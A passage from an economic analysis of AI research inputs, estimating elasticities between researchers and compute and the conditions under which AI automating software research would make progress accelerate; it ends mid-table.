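The guesses may be wrong. To agree with a κ of 0.67, the commenter would have had to guess that doubling compute multiplies output by about 1.47 and doubling researchers multiplies it by about 1.21, nearly the reverse of the original guesses. Neither original guess was based on data. The commenter's other guess, that researchers would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, implies that doubling compute multiplies output by 1.32, which is more than the original guess of 1.18.

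The remaining possibility is that research doesn't follow a Cobb-Douglas function. The more general CES (constant elasticity of substitution) family allows the two inputs to be easier or harder to substitute for each other, but using it doesn't resolve this disagreement. In any CES function with constant returns, doubling the input with the larger cost share raises output more than doubling the other, provided that the company minimises its costs. For example, if the inputs are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and compute has 78% of the budget, doubling compute would multiply output by 1.64 and doubling researchers by 1.12. So if a company spends mostly on compute, doubling researchers can't raise its output more under these functions, unless misleading prices or managers' mistakes distort its spending.

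Hiring limits and mistaken guesses together could explain most of the gap. If new researchers cost twice their pay and the true κ is 0.4, the gap for MiniMax and Z.ai shrinks to a factor of about 1.7, which is within the uncertainty of the accounts. On current evidence, κ at the leading companies is probably between 0.4 and 0.8. The estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 deserve less weight because they come from an industry average and from older image models.

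Knowing that κ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is enough for dividing a research budget. A company that spent 60% of its budget on compute would get about 8% less research input than the best split would give if the true κ were 0.4, and about 9% less if it were 0.8. Forecasts of what happens when AI supplies the research labour need a much more precise figure, because the exponent on researchers is three times as large when κ is 0.4 as when it is 0.8.

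### Measurements that would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods. They ask for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers, and for compute spending on experiments and on AI systems that do research, broken down by area and over time. They also ask each company for its total R&D spending and a matching price index, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not, and no existing index fits that mix.

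Better financial accounts would still show only what companies choose to buy. A company could measure what each input achieves by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would remove the main flaw of the regressions, which is that promising teams get more compute because they are promising.

Such an experiment is expensive, and its cost depends on how much the teams' compute budgets differ. Suppose that teams with identical resources typically differ in output by 0.5 in logarithms, or a factor of about 1.65. A company that doubled some teams' compute would then need about 85 teams in each group to tell an exponent on compute of 0.24 from one of 0.55, by the usual standards for statistical tests. If it gave those teams ten times the compute instead, eight teams in each group would be enough, as long as the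 exponent stayed the same over the wider range.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the experiment cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour. A company can change the number of AI agents on a project in an afternoon, whereas hiring takes months. But the result would describe AI researchers and might not apply to people.

Their cheapest proposal is a survey. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. If the first two answers are a and b, then:

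κ = log(b) / (log(a) + log(b))

The answer about doubling both inputs tests the Cobb-Douglas formula. If the formula holds, that answer should equal a × b, the product of the answers about doubling each input alone. For the guesses of 1.5 and 1.18, that is about 1.77. If a manager gave those two guesses but expected progress to double from doubling both inputs, the answers would imply that the inputs are complements.

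Laboratory managers know their bottlenecks better than outside commentators, but they would still be guessing about situations they have not seen. A company could test the survey by putting the same questions to managers whose teams are about to join a randomised experiment, then comparing their answers with the results. Experiments on small models miss improvements that work only in large training runs, and surveys can't fill that gap. Only a handful of companies have enough compute to find out how much these improvements matter.

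## Testing whether the exponents stay constant

Estimates of κ between 0.4 and 0.8 describe the mix of researchers and compute that AI companies use now. They apply to a very different mix, such as a thousand times as much research labour on the same chips, only if the exponents stay constant. The Cobb-Douglas function assumes this by setting the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher, so when σ is 1, the shares of its spending on researchers and compute stay constant.

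### The CES function

A CES function lets σ differ from 1. At the research level, for researchers (L) and experimental compute (E), it reads:

research input = [a·E^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). As ρ approaches zero, the function approaches E^a · L^(1−a), which is the Cobb-Douglas form.

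Suppose a planner measures both inputs so that each equals 1 today. Then a is today's exponent on compute, κ. Away from today's mix, the exponents move. The exponent on labour is:

(1−a)·L^ρ / [a·E^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]

The table uses equal weights and ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. Compute stays fixed while labour grows.

| Labour relative to compute | Exponent on labour | Research input | Research input under Cobb-Douglas |
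|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 20 | 316 |
| Without limit | 0 | 32 | Without limit |

With compute fixed, no amount of labour can raise research input above 32 times its starting level, whereas Cobb-Douglas has no such ceiling. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and leaves only the compute term, which gives 0.5^(−5) = 32.

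In general the ceiling is κ^(1/ρ), so it depends on today's exponent on compute as well as on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling if κ = 0.4 | Ceiling if κ = 0.5 | Ceiling if κ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 98 | 32 | 7.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 9,500 | 1,024 | 55 |

At ρ = −0.2, the difference between a κ of 0.4 and one of 0.67 changes the ceiling 13-fold.

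### Where to move effort when σ is not 1

With complements, 1% more of an input adds more to output when that input is scarce. In the example above, once labour is 1,000 times as plentiful relative to compute as it is today, 1% more compute raises research input by 0.8% and 1% more labour raises it by 0.2%, so effort should move towards compute. With substitutes, effort should move towards labour instead. If ρ were +0.2, labour's exponent would have risen to 0.8, and 1% more labour would raise research input four times as much as 1% more compute.

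At the output level, suppose the best split of effort is 70% software and 30% hardware, and then chips halve in price. Under Cobb-Douglas, the best split stays at 70/30. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, it moves to about 77/23, because the developer now has plenty of hardware and needs software to go with it. If σ is 2, it moves to about 54/46, because cheap chips can replace some of the software.

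The output lost to a bad split also depends on σ. In the next table, the weights in each column make 70/30 the best split, so that only σ differs.

| Split (software/hardware) | Loss if σ = 0.5 | Loss under Cobb-Douglas | Loss if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 30/70 | 43% | 29% | 16% |
| 90/10 | 31% | 14% | 7% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

A developer that suspects its inputs are complements has more reason to correct an unbalanced budget, while one whose inputs are substitutes loses little output by specialising. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, a developer maximises output by spending its whole budget on whichever gives more output per dollar.

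### Estimating σ from four laboratories

The main attempt to measure σ for AI research is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. Their data runs through 2024 and starts in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but those date ranges give only 25.

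In their model, software improves according to an idea production function, and a CES combination of research compute and labour supplies the research effort. As with κ, the purchases of a company that minimises its costs are enough to estimate σ:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

As before, w is the wage and p the price of compute. Under this equation, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation with a separate constant for each company, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time.

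The data required a lot of guesswork. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include all staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company probably used. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu divided Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three, because a press report put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending. They applied the same fraction to every company and year.

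This raw-compute version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. On these figures, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The raw-compute version ignores the growing size of AI models, however. If researchers can learn only from experiments close to the size of the largest models, they need more compute each year to do the same research. A second version therefore replaces compute with the number of frontier experiments a company could afford, x·E/T. T is the compute used for training, and x allows for lessons from smaller runs. The equation becomes:

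ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when data uncertainty is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

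The two versions disagree because they use different prices for compute. In both, researchers' share of research spending fell over the decade and compute's share rose. The raw-compute version uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies therefore spent a growing share on the input that was getting cheaper, as firms do when their inputs are substitutes. The frontier version uses the price of one frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than calculations became cheaper. By that measure, the growing share went to the input that was getting more expensive, which is how firms behave when their inputs are complements.

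Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
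| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the raw-compute estimates vary more than that suggests. With recalculated compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, about one standard error below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

The frontier column is steadier, partly because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption and puts T on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the near-perfect fit (R² of 0.98). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed.

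The raw-compute version also leaves out software progress. Better software makes experiments cheaper to run, so the effective price of research compute has fallen faster than the rental price. A rough correction adds the software gain to both sides of the equation. If compute became 1.49 times cheaper each year relative to wages and software improved 3-fold, an estimate of 2.58 would drop to about 1.4. Compute and researchers would still be substitutes, though only mildly.

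A critic of an early version pointed out that the method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute over 2023 and 2024, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. If the error multiplied every figure by the same factor, the constant would absorb it and σ would not be biased, but σ would be biased if the factor changed as compute became cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. But the estimates show that the choice of unit for compute matters more than any statistical refinement.

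### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Without a reliable σ for AI research, some analysts borrow one from other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7, or ρ = −0.4. With equal exponents today, this value caps AI software progress at about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a company adds to its existing chips. Epoch AI used the manufacturing estimate to argue that compute would soon hold back research done by AI systems.

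In Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the bottleneck is weaker. Estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of 2 to 100 times current speed. Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI.

Most estimates of σ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of σ move closer to 1. Fast AI systems might complete such a redesign in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, but AI could supply better ones too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress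 would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given capability level on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their number stays fixed because frontier models grow too. Forethought responds that over ten years, training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

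Davidson bases the final range for ρ mainly on the argument that low ceilings seem implausible. With unlimited expert labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, rely more on small models and optimise all its code. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

This is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers, and no one has measured the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the starting exponents, which the note sets equal. If κ is 0.67 today, a ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ above about −0.17, and a ceiling of at least 30 requires ρ above about −0.12. So if Davidson's intuition and the budget-based estimates of κ are both right, AI research is even closer to Cobb-Douglas than the note suggests.

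Forethought also says that ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the table at the start of this section, research input under the two values differs by 14% at ten times the labour, but by a factor of three at a thousand times. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite limits on compute, software could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware.

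A critic in the online discussion raised a different objection, that the ceiling depends on an arbitrary starting point. The critic's example is a company with all of today's chips and a single, slow employee. With equal weights, the same formula would imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could work only about six times faster than that employee, which is absurd, since ordinary AI companies already work faster than that. The formula is also symmetric, so a company with today's staff and only one man with an abacus to do its computing could use it to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

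The critic also applied the point to the past. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. If labour has grown by three, the ratio of compute to labour has risen by a factor of 100,000. Suppose the exponents are equal today and ρ is −0.4. Then labour's exponent in 2012 was about 0.01, and doubling the number of researchers would have raised research input by less than 1%. That is hard to believe, because companies were hiring researchers at the time. With ρ = −0.2, labour's exponent would have been about 0.09, which is still very low.

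Supporters of the calculation have two replies. One is that equal exponents suit today's companies but not Bob's. AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs are clearly valuable now. Bob's employer would see no point in buying another chip, so nobody there would assume equal exponents.

The other reply is to count frontier experiments again. Their number has stayed roughly level or fallen slightly, while effective research labour has grown perhaps tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. With ρ = −0.4, that growth lowers labour's exponent from about 0.72 to 0.5. Labour would then have mattered throughout, and compute would only gradually be becoming the tighter limit.

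The frontier version also gives a doubtful result for a company with OpenAI's chips but employees who think ten times more slowly. Strong complementarity implies that these employees could hardly use more compute, yet they could still automate a search over thousands of model designs. Both sides ended the exchange agreeing that strong complementarity between labour and raw compute fits the past badly, but they left open whether labour and frontier experiments are strong complements.

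### Whether software and hardware are complements by nature

Growiec and colleagues also argue from physics that hardware and software are complements, using their broad definitions of the two. In their account, all production needs physical action, which uses energy, and instructions, which are information. Hardware, including machines and human muscle, performs the action, and software supplies the instructions. If either is missing, adding more of the other produces nothing.

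People and machines can replace each other within hardware and within software. For example, a crane can do a labourer's lifting, and a program can do a clerk's mental work. The researchers expect only a little substitution between hardware and software, as when a less efficient program produces the same result by using more computing. They therefore suggest a CES function with σ between 0 and 1. σ would be zero if there were only one way to produce something, and higher if firms could choose from many techniques. They apply the same reasoning to research, counting laboratory equipment as hardware and scientists' ideas as software.

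The argument establishes that both inputs are necessary, which is weaker than showing that σ is below 1, because Cobb-Douglas output is also zero when either input is zero. Cobb-Douglas differs from the σ < 1 case only when one input becomes very plentiful, and the physical argument provides no number there. Growiec and colleagues themselves call the degree of complementarity "an open question".

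In AI, the two inputs have advanced at similar rates, as Growiec and colleagues note. The compute needed for a given language-model result has halved about every eight months since 2012, and the compute used for training has doubled about every six months. Similar growth rates make σ hard to detect because the ratio of hardware to software changes slowly. At those rates, it rises by a factor of 32 in ten years. If the output-level exponents were equal at the start and ρ were −0.2, software's exponent would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 over the decade. Noise in capability measurements could easily hide a change that slow.

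The usual way of measuring software hides any change in the exponents, because doubling either software or hardware has the same effect on effective compute. This sets σ to 1 by definition, whatever the relationship between effective compute and capability. Testing σ at the output level means checking whether a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### Software gains that grow with scale

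Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, ran that check in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the changes since 2017 saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the tested improvements together cut compute 7.9-fold compared with an older design, less than the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying their separate gains.

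They then compared the LSTM, a leading type of language model before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind today's models, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap between the LSTM and an early Transformer. Around 2022, developers adopted a better rule for balancing model size against training data, which added another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

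These two changes account for 88% of the software progress, measured in logarithms, that Gundlach and colleagues could explain between 2012 and 2023. That progress was about 3,360-fold at the frontier, or 2.1-fold a year. At small scale, all the improvements, including published estimates for ones they did not test, come to less than 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the contrast as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A developer that never expanded its hardware would have gained from software at roughly half the leaders' pace, measured in logarithms.

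Under Cobb-Douglas with constant exponents, a tenfold increase in hardware multiplies output by the same factor whether a developer uses LSTMs or Transformers. In the experiments, extra hardware raised output by a larger factor with the better software, and better software raised output by a larger factor with more hardware. These results contradict Cobb-Douglas at the output level, and a CES function produces them only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1.

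The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so reaching 2023 budgets meant extrapolating the fitted curves over several orders of magnitude of compute. Few researchers have worked out how best to enlarge LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the explained gain, so this main finding is more secure than the figure of 352.

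An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and others, found no such effect. It fitted statistical models to past results and let the scaling exponents drift over time. The estimated drift was tiny, and the paper treated it as negligible. Its method may have missed the effect because compute rose over time, which could make gains from larger scale look like gains from newer ideas.

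Scale dependence also makes S ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. The software of these models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as that of ordinary Transformers, so by that measure it doesn't improve at all. A published growth rate for software therefore needs a baseline algorithm as well as a scale.

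At the research level, compute matters again, because researchers may need large experiments to see that an idea works. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues tested several on a model of 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimportant when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory.

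Josephson concludes that hardware and algorithms are complements, and that a laboratory without large clusters will miss the most valuable ideas. He uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek saved compute mainly through improvements that work best at scale, so even a developer that used unusually little compute needed a good deal of hardware to benefit from them.

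This also responds to Forethought's point that progress continued while frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson suggests that mid-sized experiments were enough, but that these now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers could once use. His evidence is weaker than Gundlach and colleagues'. He classified many improvements from published descriptions without testing them at several sizes, and he left out the later stages of training, where experiments are often smaller. If much of the recent progress came from those stages, limited compute may have slowed it less.

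The output-level evidence favours planning for software and hardware to grow together. A developer whose hardware has stopped growing gains less from software research than the leading developers' record suggests. A government that limits a country's chip supply also reduces what that country gains from better algorithms, including those that others publish freely.

### Checking the spending shares

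Anyone with a few years of accounts can test the research-level exponents directly, because compute's share of the research budget moves with its relative price unless σ is 1. If the relative price of compute falls by a factor of z, the ratio of spending on compute to spending on researchers changes by a factor of z^(σ−1). Rearranging gives an estimate:

σ = 1 + ln(change in the spending ratio) / ln(fall in the relative price of compute)

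The table starts from a budget of 60% compute and 40% researchers.

| σ | Compute's share after its relative price halves | Compute's share after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 32% |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 57% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 2.58 (raw-compute estimate) | 82% | 98% |

It is easy to tell a σ of 2.58 from a σ of 1 with this test. It is hard to tell ρ = −0.2 from Cobb-Douglas, because halving the price moves the share by only three points, while estimates of OpenAI's share alone differ by nearly thirty points depending on the accounting. A tenfold fall in price would move the share by about ten points, but at a rate of 1.49-fold a year, with steady wages, that would take almost six years.

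The accounting doesn't have to be perfect, because only changes over time matter. If a company always leaves out employees' stock, and stock stays the same fraction of pay, the error cancels. But the result would be distorted if the company started counting experiments as training halfway through the period, or if AI agents took over researchers' work, which would make σ look too high.

The choice of price can reverse the answer. Suppose the ratio of compute spending to pay doubles in three years while each calculation becomes 3.3 times cheaper relative to wages. The formula gives a σ of about 1.6, so compute and researchers appear to be substitutes. But if researchers need experiments that keep pace with frontier training runs, which grow 5-fold a year, the relative price of an experiment has risen about 38-fold. The same spending data then give a σ of about 0.8, so compute and researchers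 appear to be complements. Whitfill and Wu's two versions disagree in the same way. Anyone running the test should use both prices and look for evidence on how large an experiment must be for its results to carry over to bigger models.

Whether an input acts as a substitute or a complement can also change over time. Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to computers in the whole economy. Computing became far cheaper after the Second World War, and spending on it rose from a negligible share of American output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as expected for a substitute. The share has since fallen to about 0.6%, as expected for a complement. It may have fallen because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

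Spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold, even as better algorithms made a given result cheaper. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is still replacing other things people could buy. This is weak evidence about σ between researchers and compute, because the comparison is between AI and the rest of the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public series of AI research budgets over several years, so an outsider can run the test only on reconstructed data. Publicly traded companies must report every year, which should slowly fill the gap. Until then, an exponent is safest to use for small changes from the mix of labour and compute at which it was estimated. With ρ = −0.2 and equal starting exponents, a tenfold change in the ratio of labour to compute moves labour's exponent from 0.5 to 0.39 if the ratio rises, or to 0.61 if it falls, so a planner should estimate it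 again by then. At OpenAI's recent growth rates, the ratio takes roughly five years to change that much, but AI agents that do researchers' work could change it within months.

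## When AI does the research: how the exponents govern feedback

AI agents already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. As they take over more of this work, the output level and the research level form a loop. Better software gives a developer more AI labour, which goes into research that improves the software again. Better chips feed back in the same way, but more slowly. The exponents determine whether progress speeds up or slows down as the loop repeats.

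Cunningham and colleagues call growth in AI capabilities "self-sustaining acceleration" if it keeps speeding up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The acceleration can be modest. Many people use "intelligence explosion" for an extreme version, in which AI makes years of progress in months.

### The condition with fixed hardware

Suppose a developer's hardware is fixed and AI does all the labour in software research. Let output, Y, be the amount of research labour that AI can supply. With hardware fixed, research labour L is proportional to S^α. Putting this into the research input L^(1−κ) · E^κ, and that into the idea production function, gives:

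growth rate of S ∝ S^(α·(1−κ)·λ − |φ|)

If the exponent on S is positive, software improves faster as it gets better. Dividing by |φ| and using r_S = λ/|φ| turns this into a condition on three numbers:

α · (1−κ) · r_S > 1

A 1% improvement in software raises AI labour by α%, which raises research input by α·(1−κ)%. In the long run, that input raises software by α·(1−κ)·r_S%. Growth accelerates if this is more than the original 1%, and slows if it is less, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI workforce.

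The table shows how small κ, the exponent on experimental compute, has to be for growth to accelerate.

| Returns to software research, r_S | Largest κ if α = 1 | Largest κ if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | growth never accelerates | 0.40 |
| 1 | growth never accelerates | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With α = 1 and κ between 0.4 and 0.8, r_S would have to exceed a threshold between 1.7 and 5, depending on κ, for software progress to speed up on fixed hardware. Growth accounting for OpenAI gave an r_S of about 1. With that estimate, α·(1−κ)·r_S is 0.64 if κ is 0.4 and 0.32 if κ is 0.67. Both are below 1, so software progress would slow down.

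If AI does only a fraction f of the research labour, the left side of the condition is multiplied by f. When f is one half, the left side is only 0.9 even with r_S = 3 and κ = 0.4.

### Better AI researchers or more of them

The condition depends heavily on α, the exponent on software in producing AI labour. If better software only let a developer run more copies of the same model, α would be 1, since doubling software efficiency would double the number of copies. But developers can also use better software to train more capable models.

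Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability (e^ECI) and K is the compute that runs the AI researchers. The quality-quantity exponent γ measures the value of capability relative to that compute. At their γ of 0.15 to 0.3, one more ECI point is worth as much as 16–35% more compute, and α is about 6.5γ, or 1 to 2. If the same improvements also proportionally reduce the compute needed to run models, α rises to between 2 and 3.

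Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, so they used 2.

With α = 2, the OpenAI figures would give 1.28 if κ is 0.4 and 0.64 if κ is 0.67. Whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware therefore depends on the value of a more capable AI researcher and the importance of experimental compute, and nobody has measured either well.

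α may also fall if training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example in which capability equals min(S, T)·T, where T is training compute. While S is below T, a 1% improvement in software raises capability by 1%. Once S passes T, further improvements add nothing, because the compute isn't there to use them. The loop would then stop, however many AI researchers a company had. Few people expect a cut-off this sharp, but the evidence that many software gains grow with scale suggests that α would fall somewhat on fixed hardware.

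### How much each gain in capability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a full research function by multiplying three elasticities:

r_S × (rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability) × (rise in capability from a 1% rise in software) > 1

With their values of 1 for r_S and 6.5 for the last elasticity, the middle elasticity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

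They estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. They assume that productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, because studies from around that time had found no clear gain from AI. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Meeting the condition throughout would have required a rise of nearly twelvefold.

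Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the 9% is probably too high. They expect the engineers overestimated their gains. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2–4% per point. The fourfold figure also applies only to people's work, which is just part of research. A fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research input by 5% per point if experimental compute has an exponent of 0.4, and by 3% if the exponent is 0.67. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of another.

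Other uncertainties could put AI research above the threshold. The 9% is an average, and AI has probably helped research more with each recent point than with earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points instead of 16, it would be 15% a point plus compounding, right at the threshold. The threshold also depends on r_S. If software improves 10-fold a year and research inputs grow 3-fold, r_S is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. If software only doubles each year, the threshold is about 24%. Faster growth in AI labour would lower r_S and raise the threshold. Research inputs may already be growing well over 3-fold a year, given how quickly OpenAI's use of compute for coding agents has grown.

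A second method uses spending shares. For a company that minimises its costs, the rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability equals γ times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If that share is 10%, an index point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. With r_S = 1 and γ = 0.3, the share would have to exceed 51%, and with γ = 0.15 no share would be enough. No company publishes the share. Accounting for cheaper inference, which these figures leave out, would lower the share needed to between 34% and 51%.

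Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds the same link between spending and progress. In his model, a 1% rise in the productivity of research machines speeds up progress in the short run by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. That share can't exceed the fraction of tasks machines can do. It also falls as AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck.

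Suppose machines do half of all research tasks and cost the same as people for the same work, so they account for 50% of spending. If they become 100 times as cost-effective, their share stays at 50% under Cobb-Douglas. It falls to about 32% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.83, and to 9% if it is 0.5. As the share falls, progress would respond less and less to smarter AI unless AI also learned to do new tasks.

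Cunningham and colleagues suggest that acceleration might also be temporary because AI may be good at improving only some algorithms. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI improves only one, even cutting that step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. They call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

### Estimates that favour acceleration

Other calculations put the feedback loop above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If they have, returns to research are high enough for AI that does its own research to improve ever faster.

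Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use a version of this test in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). In their model, AI labour grows in proportion to software. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

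The average values are λ = 1.40 and |φ| = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This speed depends on the difference between λ and |φ|, whereas whether progress accelerates depends only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, contrary to the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years.

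Chan and colleagues mean r to describe extra labour on a roughly constant stock of compute. But Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each area, during years when compute was also growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers therefore came from compute. If the two inputs grew at the same rate, the effect of labour alone is (1−κ)·r, which is 0.7 to 1.1 when κ is 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6 when κ is 0.67. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rising compute biases r upward. They also list reasons why their estimate could be too low, for example because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining.

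Davidson and Houlden allow for experimental compute, with the equivalent of κ = 0.5. Their estimate of the whole product α·(1−κ)·r_S starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and goes through several adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
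| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for ideas that work only at new scales | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

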